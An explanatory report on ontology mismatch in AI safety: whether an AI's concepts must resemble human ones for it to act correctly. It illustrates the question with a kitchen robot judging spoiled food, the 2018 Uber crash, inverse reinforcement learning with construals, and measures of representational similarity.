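# Ontology mismatch: how similar must an AI's concepts be to ours for it to act correctly?

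## What is an ontology, and what is a mismatch between two of them?

In artificial intelligence (AI) safety research, an ontology mismatch is a difference between the concepts an AI uses to model the world and the concepts people use. People give instructions in words, and an AI carries them out using the concepts it learned in training. If those concepts divide the world differently from ours, the AI can follow an instruction exactly as it understands it and still do the wrong thing. Some researchers conclude that an AI will act correctly only if its concepts are similar enough to human ones.

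In philosophy, ontology is the study of what exists, including whether numbers exist and in what sense. Computer scientists borrowed the word for a written inventory of the categories and relations that software works with. One popular definition in their field is "a specification of a conceptualization". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontology and Information Systems*, they care less about whether a category really exists than about its practical use in computation. A program that warns of dangerous drug interactions might need few concepts from drug chemistry, while a program for synthesising drugs might include no concept of an interaction.

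Researchers who worry about ontology mismatch usually use "ontology" to mean the unwritten set of concepts and relations with which a person or an AI divides up and models the world. A concept separates the things it applies to from everything else, and those things make up its extension, so the extension of "chair" is every chair. A world model is the internal model an agent uses to predict what will happen. The agent observes some quantities in that model directly and has to infer others, which are called latent variables. Temperature is a latent variable for an agent that observes only moving molecules. A representation is the pattern of internal activity by which a network or a brain encodes something.

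### The kitchen robot

Imagine a household robot whose owner tells it to throw out the spoiled food in the fridge. The robot has no concept that matches the owner's "spoiled". Its nearest one is "gives off compounds of decay", which it learned from a chemical sensor. *AI-Driven Nondestructive Measurement Technologies for Meat Quality and Safety* (Alal, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reviews similar detectors, called "electronic noses", which use machine learning to detect volatile compounds associated with spoilage. Most AI sensing systems for meat are still in the laboratory or pilot plant. The robot usually does well, throwing out spoiled fish and leaving the carrots. But it also throws out a wedge of blue cheese and keeps a tray of odourless chicken contaminated with salmonella.

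By its own concept, the robot has made no mistake about the cheese, because ripened cheese can contain chemicals associated with decay. Cadaverine and putrescine, two amines that bacteria produce from the building blocks of protein, are named after corpses and putrefaction. In *Prevalence of Biogenic Amines and Their Relation to the Bacterial Content*, Pawul-Gruba, Denis and colleagues (2025) tested 125 ripened cheeses from Polish shops, all within their expiry dates, and found cadaverine in 28% of them and putrescine in about 21%. One Camembert contained 2,871 milligrams of cadaverine per kilogram. Gorgonzola, a blue cheese, had the highest levels of two related amines, histamine and tyramine.

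The owner cannot smell what is wrong with the chicken either. As Goldberg explains in *Are the Bacteria That Make Food Smell and Taste Bad the Same ...?*, salmonella does not usually change how food tastes or smells. In *Food Safety*, the US Department of Agriculture distinguishes spoilage bacteria, which make food smell bad but probably wouldn't make anyone sick, from pathogenic bacteria, which cause illness but usually don't change food's taste, smell or appearance. Pathogenic bacteria multiply fast between 40 and 140 °F (roughly 4 to 60 °C), so an owner who knows that the chicken sat on the counter all afternoon can infer that it may be contaminated. Contamination is a latent variable in the owner's world model that the robot's world model lacks.

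The chicken is an example of a **missing distinction**. The robot's ontology puts contaminated and clean chicken breasts in the same category, and adjusting the sensor will not help because no setting separates them. The cheese is an example of a **shifted boundary**. Owner and robot both have a category for decayed food and agree that the fish belongs in it, but the robot's category also includes ripened cheese. There can also be an **extra distinction**. Pawul-Gruba and colleagues found that amine levels varied even among cheeses of the same type, so the robot might put two Camemberts from the same shelf in different categories when the owner sees no difference between them. This is harmless unless the robot uses the distinction to decide which one to throw away.

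Real cases don't always fit just one of these headings. The cheese example could equally count as a missing distinction between deliberate ripening and accidental rotting. Which description is better depends on whether anything in the robot's world model distinguishes ripening from rotting.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, divide concepts in much the same way for AI in general. Some concepts only humans have, some only machines have, and some look shared but would turn out to differ on careful inspection. Their example of a concept that only a machine had comes from move 37 by AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. They suggest that the move followed a general pattern that human players had not thought of. They say that they assume, rather than show, that humans and machines conceptualise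 the world differently.

### Mismatch, false belief and a different goal

A robot might keep the bad chicken even if its concepts matched the owner's perfectly. It might have a false belief, for example because its log wrongly shows the fridge running all night when the power had failed. Once somebody corrects the log, it will bin the chicken. Or its world model might correctly mark the chicken as contaminated, but it has a different goal because its makers trained it to minimize waste. Better information will not change what that robot does. If somebody tells the robot with the mismatch about the power cut, it will update its record of the temperature but still keep the chicken, since nothing in its ontology connects a warm night with danger.

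Psychologists have drawn a similar line for disagreements between people. Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions of Disagreement*, distinguish divergence, where two agents judge the same thing differently, from misalignment, where they represent the thing differently in the first place. Divergence is simple to compute. If Galileo gives the statement S, "the sun is the centre of the universe", the probability P_G(S), and Pope Urban VIII gives it P_U(S), their divergence is the gap |P_G(S) − P_U(S)|. For misalignment, researchers typically ask each person how alike the items in some domain are, pair by pair, and then correlate the two sets of answers. (This "misalignment" concerns how agents organise information. It is separate from the question of value alignment, which, as an article in University of Richmond Magazine explains, is whether an AI pursues the goals that people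 intend.)

The two measures can give different results. Early sun-centred and earth-centred models of the heavens made very similar predictions about where the planets would appear in the sky, so testing Galileo and the Pope on the dates of eclipses would have suggested that they agreed. More data would not have exposed the difference if it fit both models. For example, astronomers saw that the stars stay the same size all year. Those who put the earth at the centre took this as confirmation because the stars would always be equally far away, and those who put the sun there did too, because very distant stars would show no change. Astronomers could separate the models only with observations on which the two disagreed, such as those of Venus. Similarly, a thousand more rotten fish would fit the robot's concept and the owner's equally well, and only a case like an odourless chicken or a ripe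 cheese would reveal the difference.

Two minds can differ internally without having a mismatch in the sense that matters here. Oktar and colleagues mention the old puzzle of whether one person's red might look like another person's green. If both people agree on how similar all the colours are to one another, for example that red is closer to purple than to green, the difference causes no trouble for communication or collaboration.

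A false belief can also be hard to distinguish from a mismatch. A young child who watches someone pour equal amounts of juice into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one will think that the tall glass holds more. This looks like a simple factual error, even though the child has seen everything an adult would have seen. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) attribute the error to a missing concept, volume, and add that the child and an adult might find it hard to agree on how to divide the juice fairly. As a rule of thumb, facts stated in concepts the believer already has can correct a false belief but not a mismatch.

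### Shared words and shared predictions

The robot might use the word "spoiled" fluently, and it could report each evening on what it had thrown out for weeks without the owner hearing anything odd. Rane and colleagues describe an Aristotelian and a Newtonian physicist who both talk about "motion", though the Aristotelian uses the word to cover changes of quality and the Newtonian uses it for the mechanics of projectiles.

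They trace the general problem to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A linguist in a foreign country sees a speaker point towards a rabbit in the grass and say "gavagai". The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "undetached part of a rabbit" or "stage in the life of a rabbit", and whenever the speaker points at one of these, a rabbit is there too. Quine argued that no evidence from the speaker's behaviour would settle the question. Even if he was wrong about that, a limited record of agreement in using a word fits many different concepts, which is all that matters for the robot.

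A language model can define a concept correctly and still fail to use it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time, but every model had a high failure rate when asked to classify, generate or edit examples of the concepts it had just defined. Newer systems have since replaced these models, so the failure rates are weak evidence about today's AI.

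Ontologies also differ between people, to a lesser degree. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) studied how much the concepts behind common words vary from person to person. Their participants disagreed, for example, about whether seals are graceful. Celeste Kidd, one of the researchers, told Medical Xpress (2023) that some disagreements may stem from "something as simple as their concepts not being aligned". Concepts differ between professional communities too. According to *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, an essay on relations between AI safety researchers and mainstream machine learning, even the idea of giving an AI an instruction in ordinary language used to fit badly into machine learning, where setting a goal meant writing a reward function. Similarly, a food scientist who follows the USDA's usage would call the salmonella-laden chicken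 unsafe but not spoiled, though most householders would want to throw it out whichever word was used.

Suppose that one ignored words altogether and compared predictions. Two world models can agree on every observation so far and still have different variables inside, as a children's game makes plain. Two players take turns claiming a number from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. Exactly eight trios add up to 15, and the nine numbers fit into a three-by-three square in such a way that those trios are its rows, columns and diagonals:

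| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

So a player who knows only noughts and crosses can play the adding game by looking for lines in the square. Someone who watched only the moves could not tell which player was adding and which was looking for lines. The difference would show if the winning total changed to 16. Only the player who adds could carry on, because the trios that would then win, such as 2, 5 and 9, do not form lines in the square.

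The difficulty is worse with a large AI, because nobody has the equivalent of the square. *Ontology identification*, an essay on how to locate a given concept inside an AI's world model, considers a program that predicts a camera's output very well. We know that its predictions describe what the camera will show. The program may even contain a model of the scene accurate to the atom. But there is no general rule for translating its internal workings into statements about the objects in front of the camera. Good prediction shows that a program has captured the regularities in its data, but not which variables it uses to do so.

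### The claim

This report examines the claim that an AI acts correctly only if its concepts are sufficiently similar to human ones. A correct action here is one that the people it is done for would endorse if they understood the situation. The owner who doesn't know about the salmonella might be content for the chicken to stay in the fridge, but she wouldn't be if she understood. Which action is correct also depends on who the people are. Pawul-Gruba and colleagues calculate that a 30-gram portion of their most tyramine-rich cheese would contain 19.4 milligrams of tyramine. That is more than three times the amount per meal that European food-safety scientists consider harmless for patients taking an older type of drug called a monoamine oxidase inhibitor. Throwing out that Gorgonzola would be correct in such a patient's kitchen.

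The first part of the claim is that an AI must have concepts similar to ours to act correctly and reliably across the situations it will actually meet. The claim would be plainly false about single actions, since the robot with the wrong concept was right about the fish. It would also be refuted by one AI that acted correctly and reliably with concepts very different from ours, perhaps by translating between the two. Rane and colleagues hold a strong version of the claim, that humans and AI systems must align their concepts before anyone can attempt to align their values.

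In this claim, similarity is also a matter of degree, which seems right. Two people can shop for each other even if "apple" makes one think of a sweet red apple and the other of a tart green one. The claim also implies a threshold of similarity below which the AI won't act correctly. Rane and colleagues ask what would be "good enough" and propose, as a minimum, the degree of shared understanding that people who deal with one another need or commonly have, though other thresholds are possible. However we measure similarity, the measure can't depend on whether the AI acts correctly. If "sufficiently similar" just meant "similar enough for the AI to act correctly", the claim would be true by definition and useless to an engineer.

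The claim does not imply that similar concepts are sufficient for an AI to act correctly. The robot trained to minimise waste had the owner's concept of contamination and applied it accurately to the chicken, but still left the chicken in the fridge.

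## How does a difference in concepts lead to a wrong action?

A difference in concepts can lead to a wrong action in two ways. An AI can interpret an instruction using its own concept instead of the person's, as the kitchen robot did with "spoiled". It can also watch people to work out what they want, and misjudge what they value because it is wrong about the concepts behind their behaviour.

### Applying the wrong concept to an instruction

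A person giving an instruction chooses a word for a concept they have in mind. The AI matches that word to one of its own concepts, predicts the outcome of each available action, uses its concept to classify those outcomes, and takes the action with the best one. The result is wrong only when the AI encounters a case that the two concepts classify differently and the difference affects what it does. For example, a self-driving car that can't tell a large dog from a pony will still act correctly if it brakes for both.

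In *Concept Alignment*, Rane and colleagues mention a self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. They attribute the death to the car's lacking the concept of crossing a street away from a crosswalk. They cite a news story, which KPBS (2019) also carried, and that story already gave a second cause: the car's braking system was not built to avoid an imminent collision. The official accident report, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), adds several more. (The NTSB is the US National Transportation Safety Board.)

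Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, and the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicycles and "other", then predicted each object's path from its past positions and the typical goal for its category. It first labelled Herzberg a vehicle, then switched repeatedly between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle", but never labelled her a pedestrian. The software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane. It gave objects labelled "other" no goal and so treated them as stationary. According to the NTSB, the design made no allowance for jaywalkers, and to that extent Rane and colleagues are right.

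But each time the label changed, the software also discarded the object's past positions, which were the evidence that something was moving across the road. This is arguably the more basic mismatch. People assume that the bicycle they see now is the same object they took for a car a second ago. The software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, and then delayed braking for one second because Uber had added a delay to guard against false alarms. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors.

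Uber later added crossing mid-block to the goals its software could assign to pedestrians. In a simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg. But Uber had made other changes, such as keeping an object's past positions when its label changed, so the simulation doesn't isolate the effect of the new concept. Volvo, which built the car, ran simulations with its own emergency braking system, which Uber had switched off. That system brakes for pedestrians, cyclists and large animals on a collision course. It avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but its results suggest that a car could have acted correctly here with no concept of jaywalking, as long as it detected a person in the way.

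Rane and colleagues also mention an AI that learned the label "wolf" to mean the snow behind the wolf. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin built that flawed classifier on purpose for *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), to test whether people would notice the flaw. They trained it on 20 hand-picked photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted the classifier before seeing an explanation of its decisions, and only 3 did afterwards. The case shows that a classifier can learn the wrong concept when its training data fit two concepts equally well, but it doesn't show how often this happens by accident.

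The same paper has a better example, which nobody designed. A standard collection of online messages about atheism and Christianity includes headers and authors' names, which help to identify the newsgroup but have little to do with religion. A classifier trained on this collection got 94.0% of held-out messages right, but only 57.3% of websites on the same two subjects, where guessing would get 50%. When the researchers removed many of the misleading features and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 88.6% on the messages but rose to 69.0% on the websites. An engineer who compared only the scores on the messages would have chosen the classifier that did worse on the websites.

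### Misreading what people value

Nobody can write down everything they want, so researchers have tried to learn it from what people do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an AI receives a reward function, which scores what happens, and learns to behave in ways that earn a lot of reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from somebody's behaviour and infers the reward function that best explains it. Unlike a copy of the behaviour, a reward function can be applied in new situations. For example, an AI that learns from someone's meals at home that he dislikes spinach can predict what he will avoid in a restaurant.

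Formally, the observer sees a trajectory ζ, which is a series of situations (called states) and the actions the person took in them. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the person has reward function R is

P(R | ζ) = P(ζ | R) P(R) / P(ζ)

To find P(ζ | R), the observer works out how someone with reward function R would plan, then multiplies the probabilities that this planner would take each action in the trajectory. This calculation requires the dynamics of the task, T, which give the probability of each next state after each action. Standard IRL uses the true dynamics, so it assumes that the person planned with a complete and accurate model of her surroundings, apart from some random error in her choices.

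Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, show what can happen when this assumption is false. Alice wants coffee and much prefers a family bakery to a fast-food franchise. The bakery is in a closed courtyard, and the only way in is through a building that she doesn't realise is unlocked, so she goes to the franchise. An observer who assumes she knows the building is unlocked will conclude that she prefers the franchise. An assistant that made this mistake would fetch her coffee from the franchise, even though it knew she could have the bakery's coffee by going through the building.

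The model that a person actually plans with is called a construal. Ho, Abel and colleagues introduced the idea in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021), proposing that people leave out details that are not worth the mental effort. Their model predicted which obstacles in a maze people would be aware of and remember. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, give the example of a driver overtaking on a motorway, who needs to keep track of the car ahead and any car in the passing lane but can ignore one parked at the roadside. Formally, the value of a construal is the reward the planner can expect from planning with it, minus a penalty for each object it includes.

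If T′ stands for the dynamics as the person construes them, the observer should infer both unknowns together:

P(R, T′ | ζ) = P(ζ | R, T′) P(R, T′) / P(ζ)

The observer now calculates how likely each action would be for someone who has reward function R and plans with T′, and repeats this for different versions of R and T′.

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose that 95% of the time Alice does what her preferences and knowledge favour. She goes to the bakery on one walk, when it opens onto the street, and to the franchise on two others, when the bakery is in the courtyard.

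| Alice prefers | Knows the building is unlocked | Probability of the three walks |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.002 |
| Bakery | No | 0.857 |
| Franchise | Yes | 0.045 |
| Franchise | No | 0.045 |

Both observers start with even odds. The standard observer considers only the two rows marked "Yes" and ends up 95% sure that Alice prefers the franchise. The second observer considers all four rows and ends up about 90% sure that she prefers the bakery. Without the walk where the bakery was easy to reach, the second observer would have only the two courtyard walks to go on, and would put the chance that she prefers the bakery at only about one in three.

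Rane and colleagues ran simulations with much the same structure. They used three grids containing blue blocks, a pink goal and a yellow goal. Some blocks had light blue squares ("notches") that a walker could pass through. Some simulated walkers used the notches, while others treated each block as solid. In the hardest scenario, the walker preferred the pink goal but treated each block as solid, so it could reach pink in only one of the three grids. Standard IRL inferred with high confidence, but wrongly, that the walker preferred yellow, while the joint method correctly inferred that it preferred pink. When the walkers used the notches, the two methods performed equally well.

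This result was close to guaranteed, because the joint method searched for the same difference that the researchers had built into the walkers. They acknowledge that real settings have countless features a person might or might not notice, and that their hard-coded model would not be enough there.

They also showed the walkers' routes to 100 people and asked what each walker preferred and whether it realised that it could pass through notches. In the hardest scenario 70% correctly inferred the preference, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three. The researchers conclude that people reason about each other's construals, but the study shows only that they can when prompted, because the instructions had explained that a goal may seem inaccessible to someone who isn't paying attention to notches. The participants' answers correlated more closely with the joint method (0.970) than with standard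 IRL (0.757). The reported p-values fit a sample of just four points, one per scenario, so I put little weight on the difference.

A mistaken reward function can fail even to reproduce the behaviour it is meant to explain. Banerjee and colleagues simulated a driver that tends to overlook ice, and gave 100 of its trajectories to an IRL observer. The observer knew the driver's real reward function and could add a bonus for driving on ice, which would explain the route as a preference for ice. Even with the best-fitting bonus, the predicted driving was more erratic than the driver's and sometimes failed to reach the goal. They chose the scenario to show that such failures are possible, so we can't infer from it how common they are.

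They then used road scenes from Waymo, a self-driving car company, and recovered the attention biases of 215 simulated drivers from about 12 minutes of driving each. They again assumed that the observer already knew the reward function. They leave the harder problem of inferring attention and reward together, and testing on human drivers, for future work.

### How large can the error be?

To show that ignoring construals can be costly, Rane and colleagues use a theorem from Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*. It compares how well two learners perform on the true task, where one has taken the person's construal into account and the other has not. The gap between them is at most

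γ · R_max / (1 − γ)² · max ‖T − T′‖₁

R_max is the size of the largest reward or penalty that a single step can bring. The discount rate γ sets how much future rewards count. At 0.9, each step's reward counts for 90% as much as the one before. The last term is the sum of the differences between the true and construed probabilities of each next state, for the state and action where that sum is largest.

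Suppose the maximum reward is 1 and the difference is 0.1. Alice's beliefs would differ by this much if she thought one outcome of an action was five percentage points likelier than it is, and another five points less likely. At γ = 0.9, the bound is 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.01 = 9, and the maximum total reward is 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. At γ = 0.5, the bound is 0.2 and the maximum is 2. So the same small misjudgement could reduce the total reward by up to 90% of the maximum at γ = 0.9, where the distant future matters more, and by up to 10% at γ = 0.5.

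The actual gap can be smaller than the bound. Viano and colleagues call the bound tight, but in the example they give to show this, the gap is only 1 − γ times the bound. The expert takes an action that usually leads to a good state but sometimes to a bad one, while in the learner's environment the same action always leads to the good state. A standard learner that tries to match how often the expert was in each state will end up in the bad state just as often, even though it could avoid it. With a difference of 0.1 between the environments and γ = 0.9, the gap is 0.9, a tenth of the bound.

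The theorem's bound doesn't help when the mismatch is large, as in the notches example. A walker who mistakes a notch for a wall expects to stay put where she would in fact move, which is a difference of 2, the largest possible. At γ = 0.9 the bound is then 180, but values can only range from −10 to 10, so no gap could exceed 20 anyway.

Viano and colleagues also assumed that the expert acts in a different environment, whereas Alice acts in the observer's own city and is wrong about it. The difference doesn't matter as long as she never tries the door, because she takes the same walks she would if it were locked. It would matter for the driver who overlooks ice, because that driver will actually skid.

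### Must the observer share the person's concepts?

By the test in the previous section, Alice's problem looks more like a false belief than a missing concept. If someone told her the building was unlocked, she would understand and go to the bakery. Several other examples in the 2023 paper are similar, such as a driver who changes lanes because he hasn't seen the car in his blind spot. The mathematics can't distinguish the two cases, because T′ is the same whether a person has no concept of a notch or simply hasn't noticed one. Researchers had already studied this kind of inference for beliefs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an approach called Bayesian theory of mind, which treats people as planners who act on beliefs that may be false.

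The joint method also assumes that a person plans sensibly with whatever construal she has, which observing her behaviour cannot confirm. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone does not determine how much of it comes from what a person wants and how much from the way she plans. Preferring simpler explanations does not solve the problem. Alice's walks are equally consistent with her liking the franchise and planning badly whenever the bakery is on the street. The joint method excludes this explanation only by assuming that she plans sensibly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026), which infers a person's reward function together with how far ahead she plans, likewise notes that any such inference requires an assumption about planning.

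Even if we grant that assumption, the 2023 paper supports a weaker conclusion than the one in *Concept Alignment*, a paper by the same authors and their colleagues. *Concept Alignment* argues that AI systems should understand the world in terms of the same concepts that humans use. In the 2023 experiments, the observer has a richer model than the person. It succeeds because it can represent Alice's construal while keeping its own. If it adopted her construal, it would no longer know the way to the bakery.

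An AI may not need to represent the person's construal in detail. Viano and colleagues trained a learner against an opponent that sometimes took over and made the worst available move. The learner did not know the expert's dynamics, though the method works best with a rough estimate of how much they differ from the learner's own. In their grid worlds, it performed better than standard inverse reinforcement learning when the mismatch was large, and sometimes slightly worse when it was small.

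*Concept Alignment* also gives a reason for sharing concepts that does not depend on inferring people's values. An AI that shared our concepts would be easier to talk to and would make fewer "weird" mistakes that no human would make. The paper accepts that strange solutions can be welcome when the aim is discovery, but not when the AI is driving a car. This is a reasonable argument for making AI systems predictable, though a predictable system can still act wrongly.

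The case for shared concepts is stronger when the person has a distinction that the AI lacks. Suppose a pedestrian steps around a patch of black ice, and the AI watching her has a world model that does not distinguish ice from wet pavement. The joint method tries out different dynamics, but only over the states that the observer can tell apart, so none of its candidates for T′ can include the ice. The AI might conclude that she dislikes that stretch of pavement, and lead her across the next icy patch. To do better, it would have to learn to distinguish ice from water, or at least learn some distinction that lets it predict where she will slip. Neither of the papers by Rane and colleagues tests a case like this.

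## What could "sufficiently similar" mean?

To guide someone down an icy street, an AI needs a concept of ice close enough to ours to tell black ice from wet pavement, but it doesn't need to associate ice with skating and cold drinks. Before we can say how similar two concepts must be, we have to choose what to compare. We could compare what the concepts contain, which things they apply to, how often two minds have agreed in using them, which things each mind treats as alike, or which decisions the concepts can support. An AI can pass one of these comparisons and fail another.

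### Identical content

The safest criterion is that the AI and the person have the same concept. If the kitchen robot's concept of spoiled food had exactly the same content as its owner's, both concepts would apply to the same items, whatever was in the fridge. Two copies of one program meet this standard.

People don't seem to have identical concepts. The owner knows that mould makes blue cheese blue and her eight-year-old son doesn't, but she can still send him to fetch the cheese. Whether they have the same concept depends on how many of a person's beliefs about cheese are part of the concept. Holists about meaning think that a concept gets its content from its connections with all of a person's other concepts and beliefs. If they are right, a single difference in belief makes two people's concepts different, and probably no two people have ever shared a concept.

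The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued in the early 1990s that we can't replace identical content with similar content, because similarity of content presupposes identity. Suppose we say that a mother and her son have similar concepts of cheese because they share most of their beliefs about it, such as the belief that cheese comes from milk. They share that belief only if they have the same concept of milk. If their concepts of milk are merely similar, we have to explain that similarity too, and the same problem arises.

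### The same extension in every possible case

We could count two concepts as sufficiently similar if they apply to the same things, including things nobody has come across yet, even if their content differs. For example, a triangle has three equal sides exactly when it has three equal angles. A robot that picks out triangles with equal sides could therefore measure only the angles and never make a mistake, even though its concept differs from ours.

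An AI's concept could apply to the same things as ours but lack a connection we rely on. For example, a robot might recognise contaminated food perfectly but not know that contamination spreads by touch. It would agree with its owner about every item in the fridge, but it might take out the bad chicken and put it down on the salad. It would then correctly recognise that the salad was contaminated, but it couldn't have used its concept to foresee this.

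This criterion is also stricter than people need. According to Marti and colleagues, the linguist William Labov found in 1973 that people draw the line between cups and bowls at different heights and widths, and that they disagree most about atypical cases. Two people who draw the line differently can still lay a table together. Often a person has no settled answer about a borderline case, so there is no complete extension for an AI to match, and nobody can check every possible case.

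### Agreement so far

An engineer can check whether an AI agrees with us on the cases it has already seen. For a narrow job in a setting that never changes, that agreement may be enough. For example, a machine that sorts the same six sizes of screw every day is good enough if it has always sorted them correctly.

In a setting that does change, past agreement is a weaker guide. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the point with an invented word, "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so a learner with the concept of grue would have agreed with us about all of them. But it would expect emeralds first examined after the date to be blue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), the puzzle points to a need to distinguish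 predicates that we can project onto new cases from those that we can't. Goodman, in *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (2020), a French translation of his essay "Seven Strictures on Similarity", also puts the problem as a graph. Many curves pass through the same points but give different predictions for the next one. The newsgroup classifier in the previous section had a milder form of the problem, since it did well on messages like those it had learned from and badly on websites.

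Even on the cases already met, the rate of agreement doesn't show how much the disagreements cost. Suppose the owner's kitchen contains 100 items of food. Three are dangerous, and she would want to throw out those three and nothing else if she understood the situation. Say that throwing out a good item costs her $5, and that keeping a dangerous one costs her $500 on average in illness and lost work. Here are three robots she might buy:

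| Robot | Good items thrown out | Dangerous items kept | Items on which it agrees with her | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly overcautious | 3 | 0 | 97 | $15 |
| Never throws anything out | 0 | 3 | 97 | $1,500 |
| Very overcautious | 20 | 0 | 80 | $100 |

Two of the robots agree with her on 97 items, but the one that never throws anything out does her a hundred times as much harm as the slightly overcautious one. The robot that keeps everything also needs no concept of spoiled food to reach 97. The very overcautious robot agrees with her on only 80 items, but she would still be far better off with it than with the robot that keeps everything.

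### The same pattern of similarities

Fodor and Lepore had aimed their objection partly at the philosopher Paul Churchland. He had described a concept as a position in a space with one axis for the activity of each neuron, with similar concepts close together. Fodor and Lepore asked how anyone could compare positions in two brains, which don't have matching neurons. We could match the axes by what they stand for, such as sweetness, but that would assume that both brains represent exactly the same thing.

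Churchland replied that we can compare the distances within each brain. If two brains each place lemons close to limes and both fruits far from bread, they share a structure, whichever neurons they use. Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell turned this reply into a measurement in 2000. They trained small neural networks to classify colours, varying how they encoded the input and how many internal units the networks had. The trained networks arranged the colours in similar ways despite these differences. So we can define similarity between two networks without first finding something identical inside them. But the networks had all learned the same task from the same colours, so the result doesn't show that systems with different training would also agree.

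Neuroscientists use a closely related method called **representational similarity analysis**. A researcher presents the same n items to two systems, such as a brain and a neural network, and records the activity each item produces. For each system, she calculates how much the activity differs between every pair of items, for example by taking one minus the correlation between the two patterns. This gives n(n − 1)/2 numbers for each system. She then correlates the two lists. The correlation is high if pairs of items that produce similar activity in one system also tend to do so in the other.

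Another measure, **nearest-neighbour overlap**, ignores the large distances. For each item i, the researcher lists the k items closest to it in system A, N_A(i), and the k items closest to it in system B, N_B(i). She then averages the share of items that appear on both lists:

overlap = (1/n) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

If k is 10, and on average 7 of an item's 10 nearest neighbours are the same in both systems, the overlap is 0.7.

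These measures suit cases like the colour puzzle in the first section, where two people who agree on all the relations between colours get along even if their inner experiences differ. They also work for systems that have no words. But even a perfect score wouldn't guarantee correct action. The owner and the robot might arrange cartons of milk by age in the same order and with the same spacing. If she considers milk too old to drink after seven days and the robot's limit is twelve, it will serve her ten-day-old milk.

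An overall score can also hide the one difference that matters. Suppose the robot's representations of 100 items match the owner's, except that the robot puts the contaminated chicken in the same place as the clean chicken. At most 99 of the 4,950 pairs, or 2%, will differ, and the correlation can stay close to 1. The nearest-neighbour overlap for that chicken could fall to zero, but the average over all items would drop by only a few percentage points.

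Goodman also objected to similarity more generally, calling it "a pretender, an impostor, a quack" (quoted in the blog post *Similarity*, 2010). Any two things share some property, so if one shared property is enough to make things similar, everything is similar to everything else. If similar things must share every property, no two things are similar, because no two things have all their properties in common.

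Counting shared properties doesn't help either. Goodman treats a property as a class of things. In a universe of three things, any two belong together to exactly two classes, the class of just those two and the class of all three. In a universe of n things, any two share exactly 2ⁿ⁻² properties, so an apple shares as many properties with a lawsuit as with a pear.

To get the answer we expect, we have to treat some properties as more important than others, and their importance depends on who is comparing and why. In Goodman's example of luggage at an airport, a bystander may notice the shape and colour of the bags, while the pilot cares mainly about their weight and the passenger about where they are going. Asking which bags are most alike makes no sense until we know whose purposes count. Goodman adds that once we have named the respect in which two bags are similar, we no longer need the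 word "similar", because we can just say, for example, that they have the same weight.

The psychologist Amos Tversky later gave a definition that allows for all this. If A and B are the sets of features of two things a and b, their similarity is

s(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

Here f measures how salient a set of features is, and θ, α and β are the weights on the shared features, those only a has, and those only b has. So similarity can be defined precisely, though Goodman's rhetoric might suggest otherwise. But somebody still has to choose the features and the weights. *Similarity* describes Tversky's as the best general definition available, and also says that its results reflect only what we put into it.

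The same is true of representational similarity analysis. A researcher has to choose the items, the part of the network to record from, and the way to measure distance. If her items don't include contaminated chicken, her score can't reflect whether the robot can recognise it. We need a reason to choose some respects over others, and the task can supply one, as when the pilot compares weights because weight affects how the plane flies.

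### Preserving the distinctions that matter

Reinforcement learning researchers have developed a criterion based on decisions, which they call "state abstraction". An abstraction is a function φ that assigns each state s to a group φ(s), and the agent observes only the group. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a doctoral dissertation, gives the example of an agent walking down a wide, empty hallway to an exit. The agent needs to know how far along the hallway it is, but not how far to the left or right. If the hallway is N squares wide and M squares long, the agent can replace N × M states with M groups.

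Whether two states can share a group depends on the value of the actions available in them. Let Q*(s, a) be the total reward that an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on, with the discount rate γ from the previous section. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, study groupings in which any two states in the same group satisfy

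|Q*(s₁, a) − Q*(s₂, a)| ≤ ε for every action a

If the rewards represent what the robot's owner values, the robot can't group clean chicken with contaminated chicken, because keeping the clean chicken is worth far more to her. It can group two Camemberts with different levels of cadaverine, because she would do the same with both and value the results equally. For an owner who takes monoamine oxidase inhibitors, though, the robot would have to separate cheeses by their tyramine content. The criterion supplies what Goodman said was missing, the respects in which things must be similar, and these vary from one household to another.

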